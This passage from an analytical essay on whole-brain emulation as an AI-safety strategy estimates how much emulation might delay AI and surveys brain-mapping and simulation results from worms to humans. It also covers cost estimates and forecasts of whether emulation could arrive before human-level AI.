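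Private donors who support emulation because of AI risk face the same choice as 80,000 Hours' readers. At the Foresight workshop, participants voted for the most promising projects, and the winners received development grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The smallest went towards mapping how brain-computer interfaces might help with AI safety. If donors to this kind of work had not funded emulation, they would presumably have funded another safety project.

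### How long a delay would it buy?

Grace complains that people who discuss AI risk tend to treat any force as either zero or overwhelming, when it is usually somewhere in between. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much emulation would draw people and money away from AI.

Suppose that the inputs to AI grow by a factor of 1.77 every year, as the four companies' capital spending did, and that AI progress depends only on the level these inputs have reached. Now remove a share *x* of the inputs, and go on removing the same share every year. AI reaches each level *d* years late, where

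(1 − *x*) × 1.77^*d* = 1,

because growth over the *d* extra years has to make up for the missing share. Solving for the delay gives

*d* = −ln(1 − *x*) ÷ ln(1.77).

A $10 billion emulation programme funded entirely with money diverted from AI would remove about 1.4% of $725 billion. The resulting delay would be 0.0139 ÷ 0.571 = 0.024 years, or about nine days.

| Amount removed from AI in the first year | Share of $725 billion | Delay |
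|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 0.004% | about 40 minutes |
| $300 million | 0.04% | about 6 hours |
| $10 billion | 1.4% | about 9 days |
| $100 billion | 14% | about 3 months |
| $315 billion | 43.5% | 1 year |

Even these figures favour the diversion claim in one respect, because the model assumes that emulation takes a constant share of AI's funding. To keep AI nine days behind, the $10 billion programme would have to grow by 77% a year, matching AI's growth. If its budget stayed at $10 billion, the delay would fall to about five days in the second year and keep shrinking.

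They also assume that every dollar comes from AI and that nobody replaces it. If instead a tenth of the programme's money would otherwise have gone to AI, and other investors replaced half of that, AI would lose a net $500 million and be delayed by less than eleven hours. Both fractions are invented for illustration.

A diversion of a given size would delay AI for longer if growth in AI inputs had already slowed. Spending cannot rise by 77% a year for very long, and if inputs grew by only 20% a year, removing the same 1.4% would delay them by about four weeks.

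The main problem with this arithmetic is that researchers are not interchangeable with money. If a hundred exceptional researchers who cost their employers $5 million each left AI, the loss counted by salary would be another $500 million, a delay of less than eleven hours. But if losing them slowed progress as much as losing 5% of every input, the delay would be about a month. Nobody knows the right percentage, but it is probably larger if AI progress is limited mainly by ideas, and smaller if it is limited mainly by computing power.

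Grace gives an example that supports the diversion claim. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. She concludes that the economic forces behind a technology are often weaker than people think. A very valuable technology can apparently go undeveloped for a decade until a handful of people take it up, so losing a handful of people might also delay one.

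AI differs from penicillin in the 1930s because thousands of researchers in competing companies work on similar problems. If one team leaves to map brains, there is a good chance that a rival team will find whatever it would have found. The company that lost the team will also try to hire another. A hundred departures could delay AI by a month, but only if emulation attracts researchers who are both very important and very hard to replace.

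### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

Two large European projects come closest to a real test of this question. In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which used an IBM supercomputer to build detailed digital reconstructions of rodent brain tissue. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a small piece of rat cortex. The Swiss government provided most of the money, and the project closed at the end of 2024.

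Markram's Human Brain Project was much larger. In 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of two flagship science projects, with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years. In its early publicity, the project promised a simulation of the human brain. It had spent about €600 million when it ended in 2023. The money went to brain atlases, data collection, simulation software and supercomputing. It also helped pay for two neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, computers: SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg.

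There is no visible sign that either project slowed AI. Both overlapped with the rise of deep learning, from the image-recognition breakthroughs of 2012 to ChatGPT in 2022. In January 2014, a few months after the Human Brain Project began, Google bought one AI company, DeepMind, for a reported £400 million, equal to most of what the Human Brain Project spent in a decade.

This is weak evidence against diversion, because the expected effect would have been too small to detect. The project spent about €60 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the inputs to AI in those early years were worth €5 billion and growing by 50% a year, and that all of the project's money would otherwise have gone to AI. The delay would have been about eleven days, which is too short for any history of AI to rule out.

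The Commission chose the Human Brain Project and a graphene project as its two flagships from six finalists. The other four proposed computer models of individual patients, tiny self-powered sensors, simulations of global society, and robot companions. If the Human Brain Project had lost, one of these four would probably have received the money, and only the robot companions project had much to do with AI.

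Neuroscientists complained about losing money to the Human Brain Project. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter that called the project too narrow and asked the European Commission to move its funding to broader neuroscience if a review could not fix the problems. The project reorganised the following year and focused increasingly on providing data and tools for other researchers. The episode suggests that a large public emulation programme does divert resources, but mainly from fields that compete for the same grants.

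A programme designed to slow AI could try to draw more people away from the field by deliberately recruiting from AI laboratories. Neither European project had that aim, so their record can't show whether it would work.

### Rivals or complements?

All these calculations assume that emulation and AI compete for a fixed supply of people and money. The two fields may instead be complements, meaning that more spending on one raises the value of the other.

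Mapping a brain already depends on machine learning. Google Research's PATHFINDER, a tool for tracing neurons through microscope images, uses a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked reconstructions. According to Asimov Press, it cuts the human checking work about eightyfold. If a government doubled its budget for brain mapping, part of the increase would pay for tools like this one, and for the engineers and chips needed to improve them. Google evidently sees no need to choose between AI and brain mapping, since its researchers have also worked with Harvard and the Janelia research campus to record and map a larval zebrafish brain.

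Emulation also runs on the same hardware as AI. A simulation of a human-sized network at Fudan University in 2024 used 14,000 graphics processors, and Schons estimates that even the simplest model of a human brain would need about 20,000. That is about 0.05% of the 40 million top-end chips (counted as equivalents of Nvidia's H100) that will exist by the end of 2026, according to one forecast. Orders of this size wouldn't noticeably reduce the supply of chips for AI companies, and in the longer run they would give chip makers slightly more reason to expand.

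People also move between the two fields in both directions. A larger emulation field would train more young scientists in simulation, image analysis and large-scale computing, and AI companies could then hire them, probably for more than a neuroscience laboratory can pay. If an emulation programme recruited fifty engineers from AI but a hundred of its graduates went to work in AI, the AI workforce would grow overall, and the programme would not slow AI by much.

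Some advocates openly present emulation as a complement to AI. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, addresses people who want human-level AI and worry that the current method will fall short. He starts from Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that developers are using up one-time gains this decade. Computing clusters costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion are close to the most that companies can afford, and chips can only be specialised for AI once. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the time these gains run out, Koene expects progress to depend on new algorithms, which may have to come from the brain. He recommends emulation over ordinary neuroscience because it would show how the algorithms in different brain regions work together.

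An investor persuaded by this argument would move money from scaling up today's systems to brain research because it looked like a better way to get human-level AI, so the money would still be funding human-level AI. The switch would also come mainly after scaling had produced disappointing results, when AI was already slowing down and people who want to delay it would least need the diversion.

Koene's scenario also shows how easily spending figures could mislead. If scaling stalled, AI budgets would fall and emulation budgets would rise at about the same time. Anyone who looked only at the totals might conclude that emulation had drawn money away from AI, when the stall had caused both changes. It would be just as easy to miss a real diversion. If cheaper chips made both budgets grow, AI might still have grown slightly faster without emulation.

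To tell whether emulation draws people and money away from AI, someone would have to know where each person and each dollar would have gone otherwise. The losing finalists in the flagship competition are on record, which partly shows where one large grant might have gone. For researchers, employment histories would help, as would asking recruits what other offers they had. The field has fewer than 500 people, so a survey could reach nearly all of them.

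## Laboratory results: what has been mapped, recorded and simulated

An emulation project could hire everyone it wanted and still fail because nobody can collect the data it needs. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better brain models is a shortage of good experimental data, and that hardware and algorithms matter less. The order claim therefore depends heavily on how much of a brain scientists can already record, map and model. Laboratory results can show this for particular animals and pieces of tissue, but they give little idea of when the remaining steps will work.

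### Recording a living brain

Researchers mostly use calcium imaging to record many neurons at once. They alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when it binds calcium. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so the cell brightens, and a microscope films it. This method records a great many cells but times their firing imprecisely. A neuron can fire many times in a second, while a microscope filming a whole fish brain takes about one picture a second. Electrodes are fast enough to record every spike (the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires), but one experiment records a few thousand neurons at most, all close to the probes.

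Voltage imaging may eventually combine the advantages of both. Its indicator proteins sit in the cell's membrane and respond directly to voltage. One group has used it to image between 25,000 and 33,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva more than 200 times a second, though only in a single fish. The signal is faint, and the strong light it requires damages cells, so sessions typically last only minutes.

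Some of these limits come from physics. Many microscopes scan the brain point by point, so recording more neurons leaves less time for each one and makes the recording noisier or slower. Brain tissue also scatters light, and even the best methods reach little more than a millimetre into a mouse's brain. Clear images usually require holding the animal's head still, which prevents much of its natural behaviour. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

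Even a perfect recording of a brain's activity might not be enough to build a model of it. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Many different settings of a model can therefore produce the same activity. Researchers can distinguish between these settings by interfering with the brain. In optogenetics, they make chosen neurons sensitive to light, switch them on or off with a laser, and see which other neurons respond.

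### Mapping the wiring

Electron microscopy has produced nearly all the maps that show individual synapses. It destroys the brain in the process:

1. Technicians fix the dead brain with chemicals so that it keeps its structure, and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)
2. An electron microscope photographs every slice. To resolve synapses properly, each pixel should cover no more than 10 to 20 nanometres, and the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide.
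3. Software aligns the photographs into a three-dimensional stack and traces each neuron through it. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe one of Google's methods, in which a neural network starts from a single pixel and identifies all the others that belong to the same cell.
4. People proofread the result. They rejoin neurons that the software has broken apart and separate those it has wrongly merged.

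The fourth step used to take so much human work that large maps were impractical. In 2018, reconstructing a single fly neuron took about 11 hours of human work. For FlyWire, a complete map of an adult female fly's brain, proofreading took about 19 minutes per neuron, or 33 person-years in all. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Mammalian neurons are harder to reconstruct because they are larger and have more complicated shapes.

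Electron microscopy also reveals very little about molecules. It shows that two neurons connect, but it gives only limited clues about whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory, and almost none about which receptors and ion channels the cells have. Modellers need this information to work out how strongly one neuron affects another.

Expansion microscopy may help with this. Researchers put the tissue in a gel that swells, which moves its parts far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. Labels attached to particular proteins survive the process. One team expanded mouse cortex about sixteenfold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours, in enough detail to trace the neurons.

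The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to give each neuron a kind of barcode, making it produce its own combination of 18 proteins, so software can recognise two separated fragments as parts of the same cell. The barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it is with methods that use one colour. The test covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. The viruses have to reach the neurons while the animal is alive, which would be difficult throughout a human brain.

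### Turning data into a model

The simplest widely used model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the cell as a single point with a voltage *V*, which changes according to

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *RI*.

Here *I* is the current arriving from other neurons, *R* is the membrane's resistance, *V*₀ is the resting voltage and τ determines how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into many compartments and calculate how the types of ion channel in each one open and close. These models are more realistic, but have far more numbers to measure or guess.

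Researchers have three main ways to test a model. They can compare its activity with recordings they did not use to build it. They can give it a simulated body and see whether it behaves like the animal. Or they can silence the same neuron in the model and in a living animal, and compare the effects. The third test is especially useful because a model that only reproduces the usual activity may fail it.

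### Results from worm to human

The table shows that larger brains have less available data relative to their size. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the newer fly results come from Januszewski and Jain.

| Species | Neurons | Most complete wiring map | Wide recordings of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, in several individuals | About 150 in the head, 1.7 times a second |
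| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | Over 70,000, about once a second |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, in both sexes | Top third of the brain, 8 to 12 times a second |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Up to 1 million in the cortex, twice a second |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | About 100, for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery |

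**The worm.** Scientists published the first wiring map, or connectome, of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986. Nobody has emulated the worm in the decades since, which suggests that a connectome is not enough. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the map because of these chemicals. Biologists have identified 461 pairings of such signalling molecules with their receptors, and none of the worm simulations includes them.

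Zhao and colleagues introduced BAAIWorm in 2024. It connects 136 detailed model neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The team checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and estimated the properties of the others from these. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings. The simulated worm follows a chemical trail in a zigzag, as a real worm does, and removing connections between its neurons impairs its forward movement. The resemblance to the recordings is fairly weak evidence that the model is accurate, because the team tuned the network to produce it. The movement is better evidence, but it is only one behaviour, and the model has fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

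Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, without modelling the underlying biology. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. If errors kept falling at the same rate as the team added data, accurate predictions over 180 steps, about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

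**The fruit fly.** The most convincing result so far comes from Shiu and colleagues (2024), who turned more than 127,000 neurons in the FlyWire map into leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They set the strength of each connection as

strength = (+1 or −1) × number of synapses × *W*,

where the sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits, and *W* is a single number for the whole brain. They chose *W* so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive a particular feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. Everything else came from the map, from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and from earlier measurements.

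The team used the model to predict which neurons respond to different tastes or to a touch on the antenna, and which ones the fly needs for feeding and grooming. They tested the predictions in live flies by imaging neurons and switching them on and off. Of the 164 predictions, 91% were right. This is impressive because the model has only one adjustable number, so it could hardly have been tuned to fit the answers in advance.

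However, the tests concentrated on two well-studied circuits that lead fairly directly from a sense organ to a movement. The model's neurons stay silent until somebody stimulates them, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. The model also leaves out gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) and most of the effects of chemicals that alter how neurons respond. Philip Shiu co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues that praises the work, so more tests by other groups would be valuable.

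Some simulated flies look much more lifelike than this. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a simulated body with 67 segments that walks, flies and makes rapid turns like a real fly. But it is controlled by an artificial neural network that the team trained to copy the movements of real flies, without using their wiring. It is a simulation in the strict sense, and a video of it is not evidence of progress towards emulation.

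In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's central nervous system. Januszewski and Jain report that it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, more neurons than any earlier brain map. It includes both the brain, which is all that FlyWire covers, and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Researchers can now follow a signal from the eye or nose to the neurons that move the legs and wings. The map took a decade to produce, and a version was already public in 2025, so its publication shouldn't count as a sudden acceleration.

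The **zebrafish larva** has fewer neurons than the fly, but it is a vertebrate, and its transparent body makes it the best candidate for recording and mapping a whole brain in the same individual. Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) recorded one larva for about two hours while showing it moving patterns and flashes of light. Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on part of this recording to predict the rest. On a kind of task the network had not seen, its predictions for the next moment held up better than its predictions further ahead. Training the network on two other fish first didn't help.

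A smaller model that used wiring was more successful. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in one larva's brainstem, including a circuit that holds the eyes in position. Their model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons responded to eye position in recordings from 20 larvae. Januszewski and Jain report that researchers now have a preliminary dataset of whole-brain activity and wiring from the same fish, but a proofread map is not yet available.

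The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had first recorded from about 75,000 neurons in the living animal, so the dataset includes both activity and wiring. Software found the synapses, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output.

Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the mouse visual cortex, and it predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films. Training one network on pooled data from eight mice gave more accurate predictions than training a separate network for each mouse. The network could be very useful to neuroscientists, but because they trained it on the neurons' activity, not their wiring, it may not produce the responses the way the brain does.

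The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, has a model of about 230,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex. Its builders set the connections using statistics on different cell types. The model reproduced many features of how neurons respond to moving patterns, and independent experiments confirmed some of its predictions about the wiring. Although the model had passed these tests, a later study found that its pattern of electrical currents disagreed with recordings, and researchers had to correct some of the connections and add feedback from outside the column.

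Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex that surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient. They identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. Proofreading took over three and a half hours per neuron, and the first release contained only 104 fully proofread cells. The map includes no recordings of the same neurons' activity, so researchers would have nothing to check a model of this tissue against.

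### A simulation with 86 billion neurons

The Fudan University simulation is much larger than any of these models. Lu and colleagues used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, joined by 47.8 trillion synapses. Each second of brain activity took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate, depending on how often the neurons fired.

The team divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across. They used one kind of brain scan to set the number of neurons in each cube, and another to set how likely the neurons in one cube were to connect to those in another. They then adjusted the model to reproduce the blood-oxygen signals that a functional MRI scanner had measured in people looking at images. The correlation between the simulated and measured signals was above 0.98 in the regions where they fed in the signal, and 0.75 across the cortex as a whole.

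This simulation is not an emulation because its neurons do not have any person's actual connections. At the density of the human fragment, one of these cubes of cortex would contain over 400,000 cells, and the scans don't show which of them connect. The model also has too few synapses. It gives each cortical neuron about 1,000 inputs, while estimates for the human neocortex imply about 10,000 synapses per neuron. Functional MRI is also a weak test, because it averages the activity of huge numbers of neurons over several seconds, and many different networks could produce the same average. The simulation shows that existing computers can run a network of 86 billion simple neurons, but it has none of the scanned people's memories.

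### The missing update rules

A more basic limitation of most brain models is that their synapses are fixed. Researchers adjust the connections while building the model, but experience doesn't change them once it is running. A male fruit fly remembers being rejected by a female and behaves differently afterwards, but a model fly with fixed synapses would not learn from the rejection.

A human emulation with fixed synapses might remember the original person's childhood, but it could hold new information only in its ongoing activity, probably for a few seconds or minutes. It might manage a short conversation, but it could not learn unfamiliar software or continue a research project from one day to the next, so it would be a poor substitute for AI. Large language models also work with fixed connections, but they can keep a very long text available as input, which a person cannot do.

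A single scan doesn't supply the missing update rules, because it shows each synapse at only one moment. The size of a synapse gives some idea of its current strength but not of how much an hour of practice would change it. Scanning also destroys the brain, so nobody can scan it again after it has learned something.

Researchers might get around this by measuring the rules in living tissue and assuming that neurons of the same type follow the same rules in everyone. They would then need only to identify each neuron's type in the scan. Expansion microscopy could help, since it has already shown more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain. But current recordings are too short to measure the rules. Learning can continue for weeks, while recordings of large parts of a brain usually last minutes or hours. One group recorded from flies for 15 hours spread over a week, but only from a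 few neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on how synapses change in zebrafish, even though zebrafish are among the easiest animals to record.

The best sign that the problem is solvable comes from the elephantnose fish. In a study led by Columbia University and published in September 2026, researchers mapped part of the fish's hindbrain and combined the wiring with other information to explain how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain, whose team helped with the mapping, call it the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The study shows that a static map can help explain learning when researchers have other evidence about how the synapses change. However, the model covers one kind of learning in one small region, and a human emulation would need the learning rules for the whole brain.

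### From small animals to humans

The Allen Institute reports that scientists expect complete emulations of the zebrafish larva and fruit fly in three to eight years. One of its investigators co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent. If the forecast is right, a working fly emulation would answer some questions that also matter for humans. Researchers could remove gap junctions or signalling chemicals from the model, one at a time, and see which losses made it fail. They would then know what a human scan had to capture, and might avoid spending enormous sums on a scan that left out something essential.

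A working fly emulation would not remove the physical limits on recording larger brains. In small animals, researchers can map most of the wiring, record many of the same neurons and check the wiring against the recordings. Light cannot reach most of a mouse's brain, and the usual indicators of neural activity require genetic changes that nobody can ethically make in people for this purpose. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible. Researchers building a human emulation would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their shape, molecules and connections.

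Researchers hope to develop emulation methods in small animals and then apply them to larger ones, but the methods may not transfer. Many worm neurons use graded voltages instead of spikes, and insect brains differ greatly from those of mammals. The mouse would be a much better test, because researchers would have to infer what most of its neurons do, as they would in a human. But a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. At current speeds, imaging a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

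Researchers also have no agreed standard for judging whether an emulation has succeeded. A model fly that walks, feeds and courts like an average fly would be a great scientific achievement, but the safety case for emulation requires a copy that keeps a particular person's character. Researchers could run a modest test of this in flies, because even genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right, which last for days. If researchers recorded a fly's habits, scanned its brain and found the same habits in the emulation, they would have the first direct evidence that copying a brain can preserve what makes an individual distinct.

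## Forecasts and cost estimates: could emulation arrive before human-level AI?

Nobody has yet emulated a fly, so anyone who gives a date for a human emulation is assuming that researchers will get through several stages that nobody has reached. A few people have estimated a date, and their answers range from 2028 to the next century, partly because they are predicting different events.

### How researchers have dated emulation

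Sandberg and Bostrom made the first systematic attempt to forecast brain emulation in 2008, in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. They didn't know how much detail an emulation would need, so they listed eleven levels, from large brain modules down to quantum states. For most levels, they calculated the necessary computer speed by estimating how many components a human brain has and how much calculation each one requires. They then extended two past trends, one for supercomputers and a slower one for commodity computers, to estimate the first year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power.

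| Level of detail | Operations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

A $1 billion project could subtract about 11 years from the first set of dates and 19 from the second, which changes the second row to 2022 or 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if this level of detail is enough.

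These dates are only for the computing hardware, and one of them has already passed. Frontier, in Tennessee, became the first supercomputer publicly confirmed to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, and it cost roughly $600 million. The faster trend was therefore off by about three years on speed and underestimated the price by a factor of hundreds. Hardware also turned out to matter less than they expected. In 2008 they thought the likeliest constraints were computing power and money for scanning facilities, and they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. Computers have been fast enough to run a worm's neurons since the 1980s, but nobody has emulated a worm.

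The most quoted date for emulation is a median of 2064. Some writers credit it to the roadmap, but it comes from the statistical model that Sandberg published in 2014. The model draws a random date for each of three requirements and takes the latest:

*T* = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience)).

Sandberg's model calculates the hardware date from randomly chosen values for the level of detail, the computing budget (between $1 million and $1 billion), and the extension of the price trend. It assumes that serious work on scanning begins within 30 years and takes about a decade. The neuroscience date has a much wider spread because Sandberg considers it the hardest to estimate. He ran the model 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, half had it before 2064, the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% had it before 2040. In 20% of all runs, computers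 never became good enough.

The result is very sensitive to the curve Sandberg fits to past computer prices. An earlier version of the paper used a different dataset and gave 2059, which some people still quote. When he replaced the levelling-off curve with a plain exponential, the median moved to 2115. The date was later even though an exponential never levels off, because the fitted one followed the slow long-run trend and missed the speed-up after 2000. Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses.

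Critics of the early version objected to its assumptions that computing prices would stop falling for good by about 2040 and that project budgets would never grow. Both assumptions make the forecast for emulation too late. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the runs, so relaxing these assumptions could make the median date much earlier.

Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, gives a reason to expect the opposite error, excessive optimism. Emulation depends on a large network of technologies, most forecasts consider only a fraction of them, and slow progress on any of the others could delay emulation. If three technologies each have an independent 90% chance of being ready by a certain date, the chance that all three are ready is 73%. With ten technologies it is 35%, so a forecaster who overlooks seven of them will be far too optimistic. Sandberg's model uses a single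 random date for all of neuroscience, which has to cover recording, chemical signalling and the update rules. Alstott also argues that even noisy forecasts can reveal which technology is the bottleneck, which would help a funder even if the arrival date stayed very uncertain.

In an Asimov Press essay, Max Schons estimates the dates and costs of brain emulation from technology trends and conversations with dozens of experts. If researchers first emulate the brain of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human, which could delay human emulation until the late 2090s.

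Schons also forecasts the date of an easier kind of emulation than the kind that would need to arrive before human-level AI. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would be a generic human with nobody's memories or character. The safety argument requires copying a particular trusted person, which Schons considers a further and more speculative step.

### What it would cost to map a brain

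In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. According to Asimov Press's account of the estimate, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Human proofreading of the traced neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years.

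Proofreading makes up more than 95% of that total, so better software could greatly lower the estimate. If Google's PATHFINDER cuts proofreading work eightyfold on a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost between $90 million and $260 million, about as much as the imaging. Schons now thinks a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. Reaching $100 million would require both cheaper imaging and automatic proofreading, and nobody has yet demonstrated either on a whole mouse brain.

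Schons multiplies by a thousand to estimate that the first map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion, and each later one tens of billions. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers could spend only about one cent per neuron, but proofreading a single rodent neuron currently costs about $1,000.

Another way to estimate the cost is to count microscope-years, the number of years one microscope would need to do the whole job. If 20 electron microscopes can image a mouse brain in four years, that is 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would need about 190,000, at a cost in the region of $100 billion. (Wellcome's five years would make it 240,000.)

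Expansion microscopy is slower at present. At the speed one team has demonstrated, imaging a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Faster optics collect data 56 times as quickly but do not yet resolve enough detail to trace every connection. If engineers could combine that speed with the necessary resolution, the imaging time would fall to perhaps 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion.

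That last figure is encouraging, but it depends on a combination that nobody has demonstrated at this scale, and it covers only one round of staining. If modellers need to see many kinds of protein, technicians must stain and image the tissue repeatedly, which raises the cost each time. Storing the images for a year could add $2.4 billion at current cloud prices, even after compressing them a hundredfold. The figure also excludes tracing. Proofreaders spent three and a half hours per neuron on the human fragment, and at that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours.

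Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome gave a much lower estimate at the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, where he said he thought it feasible to scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. Estimates for one human brain therefore differ by a factor of a thousand, and the lowest depend on the most untested engineering.

Even $100 billion is only about a seventh of what four technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026, so a government or company that badly wanted a human brain map could find the money. But extra money shortens some stages much more than others, because a laboratory can buy twice as many microscopes but not the missing knowledge of how synapses change over weeks. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that investment does less to close gaps in neuroscience than to relieve shortages of equipment.

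### When forecasters expect human-level AI

AI forecasts disagree almost as much, partly because "human-level" has no agreed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of these forecasts for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. It finds that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power now point to the 2030s, and that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years.

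Forecasts on the website Metaculus are towards the early end. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters gave a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system, under a definition that includes a robotics test. The median for a weaker version was August 2028.

Surveys of researchers give later dates. In the latest large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, by Katja Grace and others, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from people with strong forecasting records. Its definition requires the AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The report's medians assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the expert panel gave an 80% chance.

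Late forecasts for human-level AI can overstate emulation's chance of arriving first if they use a demanding definition. The order claim requires emulation to arrive before the first AI that could escape human control, which may come well before AI beats professionals in every occupation. An AI that is better than people at programming, persuasion and research could be dangerous while still mediocre at architecture or accounting.

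Mouse brain mapping suggests how far brain emulation lags behind AI. The US National Institutes of Health programme aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring map by 2033, a few months after the Metaculus median forecast for general AI. Emulating a mouse brain would take more than a wiring map.

### A race with constant odds

Median forecasts alone don't give the probability that emulation comes first. Even if AI will probably arrive earlier, it could take longer than forecast while emulation takes less time. A simple model shows how likely emulation is to come first.

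In a simple model starting in 2026, AI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it does. Emulation has no chance of arriving before 2045 and a constant yearly chance from then on, set so that its median arrival date is 2064. This is a reasonable approximation of Sandberg's distribution. The middle half of emulation dates falls between 2053 and 2083, compared with 2053 and 2080 in his.

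Let *a* be the number of years from 2026 to the AI median. For emulation to come first, two things must happen. AI must fail to arrive in the 19 years before 2045, which has probability 2^(−19/*a*). Emulation must then win from an even start, which has probability *a*/(*a* + 19), because each technology's yearly odds are inversely proportional to the time it takes to reach a 50% chance. So

*P*(emulation first) = 2^(−19/*a*) × *a*/(*a* + 19).

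| AI median | Chance of no human-level AI by 2045 | Chance emulation then wins | Chance emulation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 15% | 27% | 4% |
| 2040 | 39% | 42% | 17% |
| 2047 | 53% | 53% | 28% |
| 2050 | 58% | 56% | 32% |

Emulation comes first about a third of the time if the median date for human-level AI is 2050, and about 4% of the time if it is 2033, close to the Metaculus date. These figures assume that emulation is possible. If there is a one-in-five chance that it never works, as in Sandberg's runs, they fall to about 26% and 3%.

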